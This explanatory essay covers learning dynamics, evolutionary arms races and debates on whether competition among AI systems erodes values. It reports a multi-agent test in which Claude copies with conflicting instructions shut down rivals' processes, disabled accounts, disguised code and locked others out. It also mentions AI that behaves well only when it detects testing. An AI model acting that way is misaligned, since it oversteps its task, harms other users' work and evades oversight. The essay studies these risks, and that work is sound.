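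The theorem is little guide to how often agents will fail to settle, because it shows only that, in this game, every such rule fails from some starting points. Almost no game has a ring of equilibria, since the ring depends on exact ties between payoffs that a small change would break. For every game without such ties, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges by choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. They also found that in games close to the counterexample, no rule can converge to the set of near-equilibria if it must stand still at all of them. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, calculated that this holds for equilibria that are off by up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The theorem does not apply to rules that use chance. Players can jump to random strategies until they land near an equilibrium,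 which will happen eventually but may take exponentially long.

The walk-straight-there rule requires players to know where an equilibrium is, and finding one is believed to be intractable in large games. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) therefore conjectured that any rule guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game requires impractically hard calculations at each step, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. They proved versions of this for two families of rules and for any rule whose progress is easy to measure. They left the general conjecture open and showed that a large class of standard proof methods is unlikely to settle it.

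### Learning rules that look ahead

An agent can respond to anticipated incentives as well as past ones. An optimistic learner adds to its scores the latest payoffs plus the latest change in payoffs, as if the trend would continue. An extragradient learner takes a trial step, looks at the incentives there, then returns to its starting point and moves according to those incentives.

This small change can reverse the outward drift. On the circle from the earlier example, with steps of one tenth, an extragradient learner ends each step about 0.5% closer to the centre instead of 0.5% further away. After 100 steps it is 39% closer. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), researchers have proved that several such methods, including the optimistic version of multiplicative weights, converge in zero-sum games. The agents' actual play converges,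 not just their average play.

The result now covers a larger class, called harmonic games. At any combination of strategies in these games, the suitably weighted gains and losses from every possible switch by a single player add up to zero. Harmonic games are roughly the opposite of potential games, such as the choice between two servers, and theorists break other games down into a potential part and a harmonic part. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues proved in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) that optimistic and extragradient learners approach equilibrium exponentially fast in harmonic games with any number of players, under a mild technical condition. They also proved that ordinary learners move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in harmonic games made up of two-player contests.

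Exponentially fast can still mean very slow. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, found that in zero-sum games the speed depends on $\delta$, the probability of the least-used strategy at equilibrium. Roughly, the distance after $T$ steps shrinks like

$$\exp\left(-e^{-1/\delta}\,T\right).$$

Ignoring constants, convergence is about 3,000 times slower when $\delta$ is 10% than when it is 50%. When a strategy's probability is close to zero, even a large change in its score barely affects how often the agent plays it. Convergence would probably be slow for this reason in a contest like computer security if the best defence included checks that are rarely worth making.

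Looking ahead can also do harm. Cheung and Piliouras showed in 2020 that the two methods switch roles in coordination games, where all players want the same outcome. The optimistic method is chaotic in its scores, while the clouds of scores under the ordinary method shrink. Agents that don't know what kind of game they are in therefore cannot simply choose the method that settles.

These results are good evidence that zero-sum competition need not produce cycles, but they assume that every player uses a suitable method. A developer who trains both sides of a contest can arrange this, but separate firms might not all choose such methods. When customers and developers copy whichever agents are currently doing well, the population follows something closer to the replicator equation, which has no term for looking ahead.

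### How common cycles are

Randomly generated games give some idea of how often play gets stuck in a loop. If two players take turns switching to their best reply, and every payoff is drawn independently, they reach an equilibrium with probability 7/8 when each has two strategies, but with a probability of only about 23% when each has 50. At every turn, the best reply is equally likely to be any of the 50 strategies. Play stops if it is the strategy the player is already using, but enters a loop if it is any other strategy the player has used before. Loops become more likely as the number of previously used strategies grows.

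Less abrupt learners can also fail to settle. In 2013 Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer simulated learning in random two-player games, varying the correlation between the players' payoffs. According to a 2019 paper by Cheung and Piliouras, the simulations suggested that learning is chaotic when this correlation is negative, meaning that one player's gain tends to be the other's loss. Milionis and colleagues cite a 2018 study whose numerical results suggest that chaos is typical more generally. Chaos can also appear in congestion games, which include the choice between two servers. In these games, multiplicative weights converges if its steps are very small and becomes chaotic if they are larger.

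Other random games favour settling. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games with many players and comparatively few strategies each. If such a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players following a simple rule are certain to reach one in all but an exponentially small fraction of such games. So a large number of competitors doesn't in itself make endless cycling likely. Real contests aren't drawn at random, though, so measurements of which AI agents beat which are a better guide to any particular contest.

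Biologists have found a similar mixture of results in models where species evolve in many traits at once. Michael Doebeli and Iaroslav Ispolatov led much of this work. In a summary of it, Rubin and colleagues, who include both of them, write that communities with few species are less likely to stop evolving as the number of traits rises. These communities tend to cycle when there are few traits and become chaotic when there are many. But as one species splits into several, evolution slows and often stops completely. A plausible reason is that each new species takes up room that its neighbours could otherwise have moved into.

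If AI systems behave the same way, a market with a few very flexible systems would be the least stable, while one with many specialists might settle, at least until someone released a system outside the existing niches. Such a market would also help preserve a variety of values, if the specialists differed in values and not only in skills.

More variety can reduce cycling between enemies as well. Rabajante, Tubay and colleagues (2015), in *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system*, simulated up to 20 types of host and 20 types of parasite, with each parasite best at infecting one host. Whenever one host became dominant, its parasite multiplied and reduced its numbers, and another host took its place. This cycling could continue indefinitely, but the range of conditions that allowed it shrank as the number of types grew. It required parasites to die at an intermediate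 rate and hosts to be able to recover from very low numbers. The cycling faded when all parasites infected all hosts about equally well. By the same reasoning, an attack tool that worked equally well against every AI system would give rare systems no advantage over common ones.

Lasting cycles are even harder to sustain in small populations, because chance can eliminate a type while it is rare. In *Speed of adaptation and genomic footprints of host-parasite coevolution* (Tellier, Moreno-Gámez and Stephan, 2013), simulated types survived long term only in the largest population, of 10,000, and only within a limited range of fitness penalties.

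### Bacteria and water fleas

In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues set up a rock-paper-scissors competition among three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain made a toxin, one was sensitive to it and one was resistant. The toxin-maker killed the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one because resistance slows growth, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin-maker because making the toxin slows growth even more.

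When the bacteria grew on an undisturbed surface, all three strains survived, as patches of each strain spread into patches of the one it could beat. When they grew in a well-mixed flask, the toxin-maker wiped out the sensitive strain and then lost to the resistant one, leaving only the resistant strain. Each strain could beat the same rival in both settings, but on the surface it met mostly its neighbours, while in the flask it met the whole population. Having each strategy beat one rival and lose to another therefore isn't enough to keep a cycle going, and AI systems that all compete in one global market would be more like the bacteria in the flask.

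A pond in Belgium provides evidence from outside the laboratory. The water flea *Daphnia* leaves dormant eggs in the mud, and a bacterium that infects it leaves spores, so each layer of sediment preserves hosts and parasites from the same period. In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues hatched eggs and revived spores from successive layers. They then exposed the fleas to parasites from the same layer and from earlier and later ones.

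On average, parasites from the fleas' own time infected them best. If parasites had simply become more powerful, those from later layers should have done better. The result is what one would expect if parasites keep adapting to whichever hosts are currently common and become worse at infecting earlier types. It counts against steady escalation in the power to infect, but hosts and parasites that kept changing without ever returning to old types would produce much the same pattern.

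## The view that competition escalates without end

Unlike the bacteria and water fleas in the Belgian pond, some predators and prey seem to have pushed each other in one direction for a long time. In 1983 Robert Bakker compared fossil mammals from the Paleocene to the middle of the Eocene, roughly 20 million years. In open country, both the plant-eaters and the carnivores that chased them evolved limbs better suited to running, and the plant-eaters apparently changed faster. Marrow, Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics of predator prey systems*, cite this as a possible arms race but add that such evidence is hard to find.

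### How one adaptation provokes the next

The biologists Dawkins and Krebs gave the classic account of evolutionary arms races in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). Faster predators give an advantage to faster prey, which in turn give an advantage to still faster predators. If each side keeps adapting to the other, the result may be what they call a runaway escalation.

The two sides of an arms race may have opposite goals or the same goal. Cuckoos lay eggs in other birds' nests, so the host birds benefit from spotting foreign eggs and the cuckoos benefit when their eggs go unnoticed. Males that fight over mates all benefit from being bigger. Dawkins and Krebs thought that races of this second kind matter mainly within a species, because rival species tend to diverge. They suggested that fights between males might help explain why many lineages get larger over time, and even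 why some die out. AI agents that run on similar models and sell the same service are more like rival males than rival species, at least until some of them start selling different services.

Dawkins and Krebs also argued that the side with more to lose should evolve faster. A rabbit that gets caught loses its life, while a fox that fails to catch one loses only its dinner and can still breed, so selection removes slow rabbits faster than slow foxes. They called this the life-dinner principle, and textbooks still use it to explain why most hunts fail.

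In *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma*, Humphreys and Ruxton collect several objections to the life-dinner principle. Peter Abrams pointed out in 1986 that a predator that fails often enough starves, so failure can kill either side, though it kills the predator more slowly. Other biologists have argued that the pressure on each side depends on how much the other matters to it. A predator that causes few of a prey species' deaths but eats little else is under more pressure to adapt than its prey. By the same reasoning, a bank that one group of hackers could ruin might adapt faster than the hackers if they had plenty of other targets. The hackers might adapt faster if they depended on that one bank and the bank faced bigger threats.

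Even Dawkins and Krebs did not think that every arms race goes on forever. They described some races that end in extinction and others that cycle endlessly. A race can also stop because one side reaches its best form and keeps the other from reaching its own, or because neither side can improve by small changes, as may have happened with flowers and bees. Marrow and colleagues modeled predators and prey that evolve in body size, and got two of these outcomes. Under some settings both sizes stopped changing, and under others they cycled forever. They also note that a predator that evolved much faster than its prey could wipe out the prey and then die out itself.

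### A race with and without costs

Simple arithmetic shows what would keep a race going. Let $x$ be one side's trait, such as a fox's speed or the computing power behind a company's trading agent, and let $y$ be the rival's. Suppose that each side's success equals its lead, which is $x-y$ for one and $y-x$ for the other. One more unit of the trait then brings either side one more unit of success, whatever the other does. If both raise their traits at a rate $k$ times this gain,

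$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = k, \qquad \frac{d(x-y)}{dt} = 0.$$

Two sides that start level stay level while both traits rise forever.

This can happen even if success is not proportional to the lead. Suppose the chance of winning depends only on the lead and rises smoothly with it. When the sides are level, a small improvement by one side then raises its chance of winning by the same amount whether both traits stand at 1 or at 1,000. But against a fixed obstacle, further improvement eventually brings little. For example, strengthening a lock that already defeats every burglar has no benefit unless the burglars improve too.

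Now let the trait become more expensive as it rises, so that each extra unit costs 0.1 times the level already reached. A trait of $x$ then costs $0.05x^2$ in total, and the first side earns

$$x - y - 0.05x^2.$$

An extra unit still brings in 1, so each side gains by adding units while $0.1x$ is less than 1 and loses by adding them once it is more. Both therefore stop at 10, where each has given up 0.05 × 100 = 5 and neither has a lead.

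| | Rival stays at 0 | Rival goes to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from staying at 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Earnings from going to 10 | 5 | −5 |

Both sides would be better off if neither had started, but going to 10 is the better choice whatever the rival does. Each side may keep the same values throughout, but it has less left to devote to them, which is one reason some writers expect escalation to destroy values.

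The same arithmetic applies when the stakes are unequal, as when the rabbit runs for its life and the fox for its dinner. If a unit of lead is worth 2 to the rabbit and 1 to the fox, the rabbit stops escalating at 20 and the fox at 10, so the race ends with the rabbit permanently ahead.

A fall in costs, however, restarts the race. If each extra unit costs 0.05 times the current level instead of 0.1 times, both sides go to 20 and spend 0.025 × 400 = 10 each. Halving the cost of each unit doubles both the final level of the trait and the total each side spends to reach it. If costs kept halving, the stopping point would keep rising. A race between AI systems could continue for as long as computing and training kept getting cheaper, provided both sides could afford the rising total. Organisms have no such steady fall in costs, and in some laboratory populations costs appear to have slowed arms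 races.

A race can also stop when each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 40, every unit of effort costs 1, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, $x/(x+y)$. When both make the same effort, an extra unit is worth $10/x$, so they stop at 10 each, where that equals its cost. A lead of one unit matters less as both sides grow. Ten extra salespeople help a firm a great deal if its rival has five, and hardly at all if its rival has 5,000. But in high-speed trading, the agent that reacts a microsecond sooner may take the whole trade, however fast both agents already are, so that kind of contest is more likely to keep escalating.

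### Whether improvements run out

A race can last only as long as the competitors can find improvements. Rosenzweig and colleagues expected competitors to run out of improvements because of trade-offs between traits. But a long experiment with *E. coli* suggests that competitors can keep improving for much longer than one might think.

Richard Lenski started the experiment in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid with a small amount of glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive and grow in competition with other samples.

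Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested two curves that earlier work had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. Let $w$ be a population's growth rate divided by that of the original strain when the two compete, and let $t$ be the number of generations. The curves are

$$w = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = (1+0.00515\,t)^{0.095}.$$

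Both curves flatten out over time, but the first can never exceed a fitness of about 1.70 and the second has no ceiling. The team ran more than 1,100 new competitions using nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose in all nine, by 5.1% on average. The curve with a ceiling had predicted a rise of 1.3%, and the one without a ceiling 3.9%.

This appears to be real progress rather than a cycle in which old strains could win again. In an earlier study of one population, hundreds of competitions among 21 samples gave no significant evidence that A could beat B, and B beat C, without A also beating C. The progress is very slow, though. On the curve without a ceiling, the bacteria reach 1.5 times their original fitness after about 14,000 generations, but doubling it takes about 286,000 generations, or some 120 years. Measurements cannot rule out a higher ceiling,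 and Lenski and colleagues conclude only that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time".

The numbers also depend on the definition of fitness. The *E. coli* team compares growth per generation, while other laboratories compare growth per feeding cycle. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) shows that these two measures can rank the same mutants differently.

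In Lenski's experiment, mutants compete within each flask, but the researchers keep conditions constant, and no virus, predator or rival species evolves alongside the bacteria. The experiment therefore supports one premise of the case for endless escalation, that improvements need not run out, but it does not test whether coevolving rivals drive each other to improve. Because these bacteria kept improving without a coevolving enemy, a long run of improvement is not necessarily evidence of an arms race.

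In a 2019 experiment at OpenAI, the agents had opponents to respond to, but they eventually stopped improving. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders scored when none of them was in view, and the seekers scored when they could see a hider. The agents earned no points for using the objects. They learned by self-play, training against current or past versions of themselves.

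At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders needed only about 10 million more games to learn to lock the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move. About 270 million games later, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The simulated physics allowed this, but the designers hadn't planned for it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before the search began.

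The seekers found no counter to that tactic. Baker and colleagues thought the game as built probably allowed no further major strategies. The agents had escalated, with each side's new tactic making the other's old one inadequate, but a small set of objects allows only a limited number of tactics. AI systems that compete over real software or markets have far more to work with, and they also create new objects. The experiment therefore shows how a limited environment can end a race, but gives little idea of how long a race would last without such limits.

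### Endless replacement without escalation

In Mahadevan and Fisher's simulated ecosystems, strains replaced one another endlessly in what they call the Red Queen phase, but this turnover was not an arms race. In one simulation with 50 resources, the number of strains grew from one to about ten and then levelled off. After that, each newcomer that established itself displaced one resident on average.

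Mahadevan and Fisher tracked how well the strains could grow on the available resources, regardless of which other strains were present. This all-round ability rose at first but then stopped rising, whereas in an arms race some ability would have kept rising. Later newcomers succeeded because they suited the particular mix of residents they met. For the same reason, a strain that had died out long ago would have had a substantial chance of getting back in if the simulation had allowed it to return. In an arms race, the residents would probably have improved too much for it to compete.

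Mahadevan and Fisher drew most newcomers at random rather than deriving them from existing strains. They got similar results with mutants, as long as the mutants differed substantially from their parents. The simulations are therefore a better guide to markets where developers keep releasing quite different AI systems than to markets where they make small adjustments to existing systems.

The slowing oligarch phase looks more like an arms race in that the community's average fitness kept rising. It occurred when the correlation between two strains' effects on each other exceeded about 0.65. Mahadevan and Fisher suggest that a new strain can usually enter such a community only if it benefits from the dominant strains. Because effects tend to be mutual, it helps those strains in return.

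Strains could stay dominant after the conditions that made them dominant had changed. When the correlation was suddenly reduced, a handful of dominant strains kept their positions while the smaller strains around them went back to steady turnover. If the strains were AI systems with different values, a few sets of values could likewise stay influential while many others came and went.

The same models can produce something much closer to endless escalation, depending on how rare newcomers with very large all-round advantages are. If each further unit of advantage halves the number of potential newcomers that have it, the typical margin by which a newcomer beats the residents stays the same as the residents improve. If large advantages are rarer than this, the margin shrinks, and the community can reach the steady turnover of the Red Queen phase. If they are common enough, the margin grows.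 All-round ability then keeps climbing and diversity collapses until a single strain is left, which lasts only until a fitter one replaces it.

A series of AI systems that each took over the whole market would resemble this last case. Whether this happens would depend on how often developers make large general advances compared with small or specialised ones. The models show why this relative frequency matters, but it can't be calculated from them.

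### Conflict between Claude agents

Agents can also escalate within hours, without any evolution. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one piece of software. Each copy had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the company did 120 runs for each of several models.

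All the models soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction. They wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down rivals' processes, disabled rivals' accounts, and disguised their own code as a rival's. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access to avoid "an infinite deploy war". Some runs ended when one agent locked out the rest, and others ended when all but one gave up. In many runs, the agents realized that they had conflicting instructions, removed their sabotage, and agreed to a truce.

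Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent first locked out the others and later let them back in. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force more quickly.

The agents in each run responded to one another's tactics, as the hiders and seekers did, but they did not coevolve across generations. Anthropic describes no step in which the winners of one run were copied into the next or trained on what had worked. Selection in these contests therefore cannot explain the newer models' greater readiness to make peace. The fights are also weak evidence of differences in values, since all three agents in a run used the same model and fought because their instructions conflicted.

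Repeated contests of this kind could become coevolution if customers or developers copied the agents that did best. The traits that spread would depend on what they counted as success. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest software, and the losers gave up their assignments. A customer whose agent had conceded might replace it with a more forceful one, while a company that owned all three agents might prefer ones that conceded sooner.

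## Rival views of what competition does to values

If customers kept replacing the agents that conceded, more forceful tactics would spread. Writers on AI disagree about how this would affect the agents' values. Some expect competition to wear away any value that doesn't help an agent spread. Others think an agent can copy whatever strategy is winning and still keep its values. A more hopeful view is that competition rewards cooperation, and that values such as kindness and fairness grow out of it.

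### The view that competition erodes values

In 2023 Hendrycks argued that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasoned that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and that it may become the main force shaping AI because companies and armies under pressure will put performance ahead of safety. He calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. By this definition, a lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish, and an AI system that takes over someone's job often is too.

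Much of the case rests on the idea that an agent with fewer scruples has more options. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent to break it whenever the expected fines are smaller than the profits. Each agent earns 100 a year lawfully and gets ten chances a year to cheat. If cheating brings in 5 and carries a 20% risk of a fine of 10, each chance is worth 5 − 2 = 3 on average, so the second agent averages 130 a year. If the fine is 40, each chance is worth 5 − 8 = −3, so the second agent obeys the law too and both earn 100. The scruple never raises the first agent's average earnings and sometimes lowers them.

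The higher fine makes the two agents behave alike, but their values still differ. Hendrycks thinks this is why thousands of generations of punishment have not rid humanity of aggression and deceit. People who misbehave only when they expect to get away with it mostly avoid punishment. An AI system that could tell when it was being tested would avoid punishment in the same way.

Hendrycks expects the erosion to go further if AI systems can edit their own values. Some might come to value their own spread directly, and they would spread faster than agents that also cared about beauty or friendship. Hendrycks calls this "fitness convergence".

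This argument's main weakness is that it leaves out how others respond. If clients trusted the law-abiding agent and paid it 40 more a year, it would earn 140 and beat its rival. People also choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose dogs, though Hendrycks expects competition to weaken their control. Because "selfish" describes behaviour, the argument predicts strategies better than values. An AI system that puts people out of work, for example, may have no goal except pleasing its owner.

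The economist Robin Hanson reached a similarly bleak conclusion in 2018 without assuming that selection favours selfishness. He thinks values have changed over history roughly like a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction. After $n$ equal steps, the typical distance from the start is $\sqrt{n}$ steps, so 100 steps lead about 10 steps away. This distance grows without limit. If AI made society change 100 times as fast, values would move about ten times as far in a century.

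Designers might protect an AI system's values by keeping them in a small, separate part of the system, shielding them from changes elsewhere and storing copies. Hanson accepts that this could reduce how much each agent's values change, but influence would still pass from some agents to others, as when owners replaced agents that valued honouring agreements in the earlier example.

Hanson doesn't think AI poses a special threat of value drift, since human cultures can also drift very far, and AI systems that take over human roles will at first need fairly human values. Stopping the drift might require something like a world government, which Hanson considers too difficult and dangerous to attempt for now. People who don't mind if their descendants have very different values have less reason to worry.

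One objection is that the past may be a poor guide. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that earlier regimes lost control of their societies' values through invasion, revolt, the deaths of leaders and new technologies that favoured different values. AI could remove some of these causes, because AI systems need not age and an automated army need not mutiny. But removing ageing might make little difference. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without it. And if many AI systems held power, some could still conquer or outgrow others.

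In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks more narrowly whether good values would be at a disadvantage if AI systems did all the work and developers could give them any values they liked. People would no longer be competitive as workers, but their values might still be if AI systems act on them, just as parents can protect their children by hiring a guard.

Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on what the rivals want. In an ordinary arms race, such as the earlier one with rising costs, both sides would be better off if they agreed to stop. Better technology may make such agreements easier to keep. But they are much harder to reach with what Carlsmith calls a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

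Suppose one side in that race enjoys building up its trait, so that each unit is worth an extra 0.5 to it. Its payoff is now

$$x - y - 0.05x^2 + 0.5x.$$

It stops at 15, where $0.1x = 1.5$, while its rival still stops at 10. By its own standards it earns 15 − 10 − 11.25 + 7.5 = 1.25, more than the 0 it would get if neither side had started. Its rival earns 10 − 15 − 5 = −10. The rival could pay it to stop, but an agent that cared only about growth would spend the payment on growing.

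Carlsmith gives the example of a race through space, in which a locust-like agent might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something else could not copy this tactic without destroying what it was competing for.

Good values could handicap an agent in other ways, such as by leading it to refuse to lie, avoid methods that cause suffering, spend resources protecting frail human bodies, or stop to think about whether its goals are right. Competition may also favor, though less strongly, agents that start to value power for its own sake instead of as a means.

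How serious this is depends on which rivals appear and whether territory is easy to defend. Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to pick the worst competitor from all possible value systems, because real competition may never produce it. If territory is easy to defend, a locust-like agent can burn only what it already holds. A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defense is easy, and so estimated that doing nothing about such agents would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people feel so confident about how wars in space would go.

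A world of such agents might not be worthless, either, because they would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and fight one another, and consciousness may come with that intelligence. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures probably require limits on competition, but finds the idea frightening because an authority strong enough to impose those limits could become tyrannical or end growth and discovery.

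### The view that values can stay fixed while strategies change

A value is a handicap only if it stops an agent from doing what its rivals do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers what follows if it doesn't. He assumes that for any strategy an AI with alien values could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a matching one and gain about as much "flexible influence", which is influence, such as money, that they can later use for whatever they want.

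The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, where having an extra mark on the board never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

Christiano takes an example from Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI system with different values controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each can expect 1% of the future, and people as a whole keep 99%.

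Under this assumption, an agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make people happy would do the same things until it was time to use what they had gained. Competition would still select among strategies, but not between the two sets of values. Writers call this decoupling, meaning that competition no longer affects which values hold influence.

The symmetry can fail if people are less patient than the AI. Suppose people hold 99 units of resources and the AI holds 1. If people spend 90% of theirs on themselves today while the AI saves everything, people have 9.9 units left to invest and the AI still has 1, so the AI's share of the future rises from 1% to about 9%. In an exchange with the writer Wei Dai, Christiano accepted that an AI might gain this sort of advantage, but he said it would happen only once, after which both sides would grow at the same rate.

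Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could cost much of the future's potential value. People may also be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. An AI system that defers to its owners' mistaken wishes might then do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano shared some of these worries, including that people might hand their resources to an AI system that only seemed trustworthy. The post presented strategy-stealing as an assumption made for the sake of argument.

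Even an agent that can copy every winning strategy must keep its values until it is ready to act on them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this will be possible once AI can do everything a person can. They think institutions run by such systems could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. A written text offers little guidance on questions its authors never imagined, but an institution could store a mind, either a copied human brain or an AI built for the purpose, and ask it about new dilemmas much later.

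Spare copies protect stored information from accidental damage. Suppose each copy of an item has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. If three copies vote, the result is wrong only when at least two of them are:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

That is about 1 chance in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000.

But an AI system with undamaged data could still change its values as it learned. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values are too, new experiences might shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for important decisions, an institution could restart copies of the original mind, brief them in different ways and compare their answers. Fresh copies could also supervise those that had been working for a long time.

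Voting among copies of an AI removes random changes, but it doesn't help if the same argument would sway them all. A very cautious institution could ban such arguments, or even stop philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to.

Their main case relies on an institution that nobody else can challenge, which a multipolar scenario rules out. But they mention conditions under which values might stabilise without one: no major technologies left to invent, no human ageing, cheap and reliable ways to give AI any goal, and AI systems that are equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals. The last condition is close to the strategy-stealing assumption, so durable storage can't replace that assumption.

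Those who expect competition to keep shaping values can reply that it may do so even among patient, intelligent agents, because an agent that wants its successors to share its values has to check that they do. An agent that would accept any successor of its own gaining power, whatever its values, can skip much of this work. If checking takes a lot of resources, selection may favour agents that tolerate some change in values.

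Suppose an AI system has enough resources to build ten successors, and each check uses up some of those resources:

| Checking | Successors built | Share that keep its values | Successors with its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Light | 9.8 | 97% | 9.5 |
| Thorough | 8 | 100% | 8 |

Light checking produces the most successors with the original values. But if the values of 3% of each generation change, and the changed systems multiply just as fast, just under half of an agent's descendants will still have its values after 23 generations. An agent could therefore use the best available method for spreading its values and still see them become a minority among its descendants.

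The same trade-off arises before an agent builds any successors. A person who fears losing their faith may avoid learning new things, and a government that fears rebellion may refuse to found colonies. Some countries lost control of colonies that later became very powerful, and those colonies spread parts of their founders' culture further than a more cautious country could have. These cases are only suggestive evidence about AI, because no government could inspect its colonists' minds or restore them to an earlier state.

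The result also depends on how much of the system's resources checking uses. If thorough checks used only 1%, the system could build 9.9 successors that all shared its values, a better result than light checking gives. Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to think that people could eventually test digital minds very well, by running copies through simulated situations and examining their internal workings. But they assume that a dominant institution could use slow and inefficient methods because it could keep rivals from using less reliable AI. Competing firms might not be able to use such methods.

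If checking continues to take a lot of resources, building AI systems to compete now and serve human values later would be risky, because those values would have to survive a long series of redesigns. Some disasters would also become less likely. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips forever would have to spend resources on the same checks, and might lose out to systems with less rigid goals.

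In such a world, it would also be hard to shield people's own thinking from the competition. People could in principle take their time deciding what they want while AI systems compete on their behalf. But if the systems take orders from people, rivals have a reason to manipulate those people. In unfamiliar situations, the systems might also have to ask their owners what they want before the owners have worked it out.

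### The view that competition produces cooperative values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that fierce competition need not destroy everything of value. Plankton compete intensely for light and nutrients in water that is much the same over great distances, yet no single species has replaced all the others. An organism that uses more energy on one ability has less for the rest, and each new species creates opportunities for others. When a species becomes very common, its rivals also gain more by specialising in beating it, much as hawks in Hawk-Dove do worse when they are too common.

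That explains diversity, but plankton presumably have no values. Millidge's main evidence is that humans, who have values, also came out of harsh competition. Individuals who worked together could defeat those who fought alone, so affection and friendship spread. Anger and envy helped groups punish cheats and stop anyone from becoming too powerful. Later generations turned these feelings into ideas they could teach, such as duty, honour and justice. Millidge thinks that without competition, values would mostly drift at random, and people would not like most of the results.

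Millidge thinks cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, and that AI systems might not meet them:

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI might fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Weaker agents can unite against a bully | One system becomes stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Both sides benefit from dealing with each other | Each system wants only one thing, so they have little to exchange |
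| Repeated dealings and reputation | A cheat loses future business | Systems merge, so there are no separate parties to deal with each other |
| Cheating that others must prevent | Many values exist to discourage it | Systems read one another's minds, and cheating becomes impossible |
| Limited computation | Agents need simple rules such as "don't steal" | Systems can work out exactly when stealing would pay |

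Agents also need to communicate well enough to make agreements.

Power could be quite unequal before the first condition failed. An agent with 30% of the world's power might be stronger than any other, but the rest could still defeat it together. There is a wide gap between being stronger than any single rival and being stronger than all rivals combined, and Millidge expects a lot of coalition-building in that gap.

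The copycats in the earlier price agreement showed why repeated dealings matter. How likely must another meeting be? Take the same payoffs (3 for keeping the agreement, 5 for cheating once and 1 at every meeting after that), and let $\delta$ be the chance, after each meeting, that the sellers will meet again. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

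which is true when $\delta$ is at least one half.

However, a seller that cares only about money would also keep the agreement if it expected repeated dealings, so repetition can explain cooperative strategies without explaining cooperative values. Millidge uses limited computation to explain the values. An agent that can't work out the consequences of every deal may do better with a fixed rule against cheating, and a rule that it follows even when nobody is watching begins to look like a value.

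Suppose that in one deal out of ten, an agent could cheat safely and gain an extra 2 points. Finding every such chance would gain it 0.2 points per deal on average. If the calculation uses resources worth 0.5 points per deal, the agent does better to follow a rule against cheating and skip the calculation. If the calculation uses only 0.05 points' worth, the calculating agent comes out 0.15 points ahead. More efficient computing could therefore remove the advantage of having scruples. Millidge accepts that very capable AI systems might cooperate all the time without having values in the usual sense, because they would always be calculating whether to cheat.

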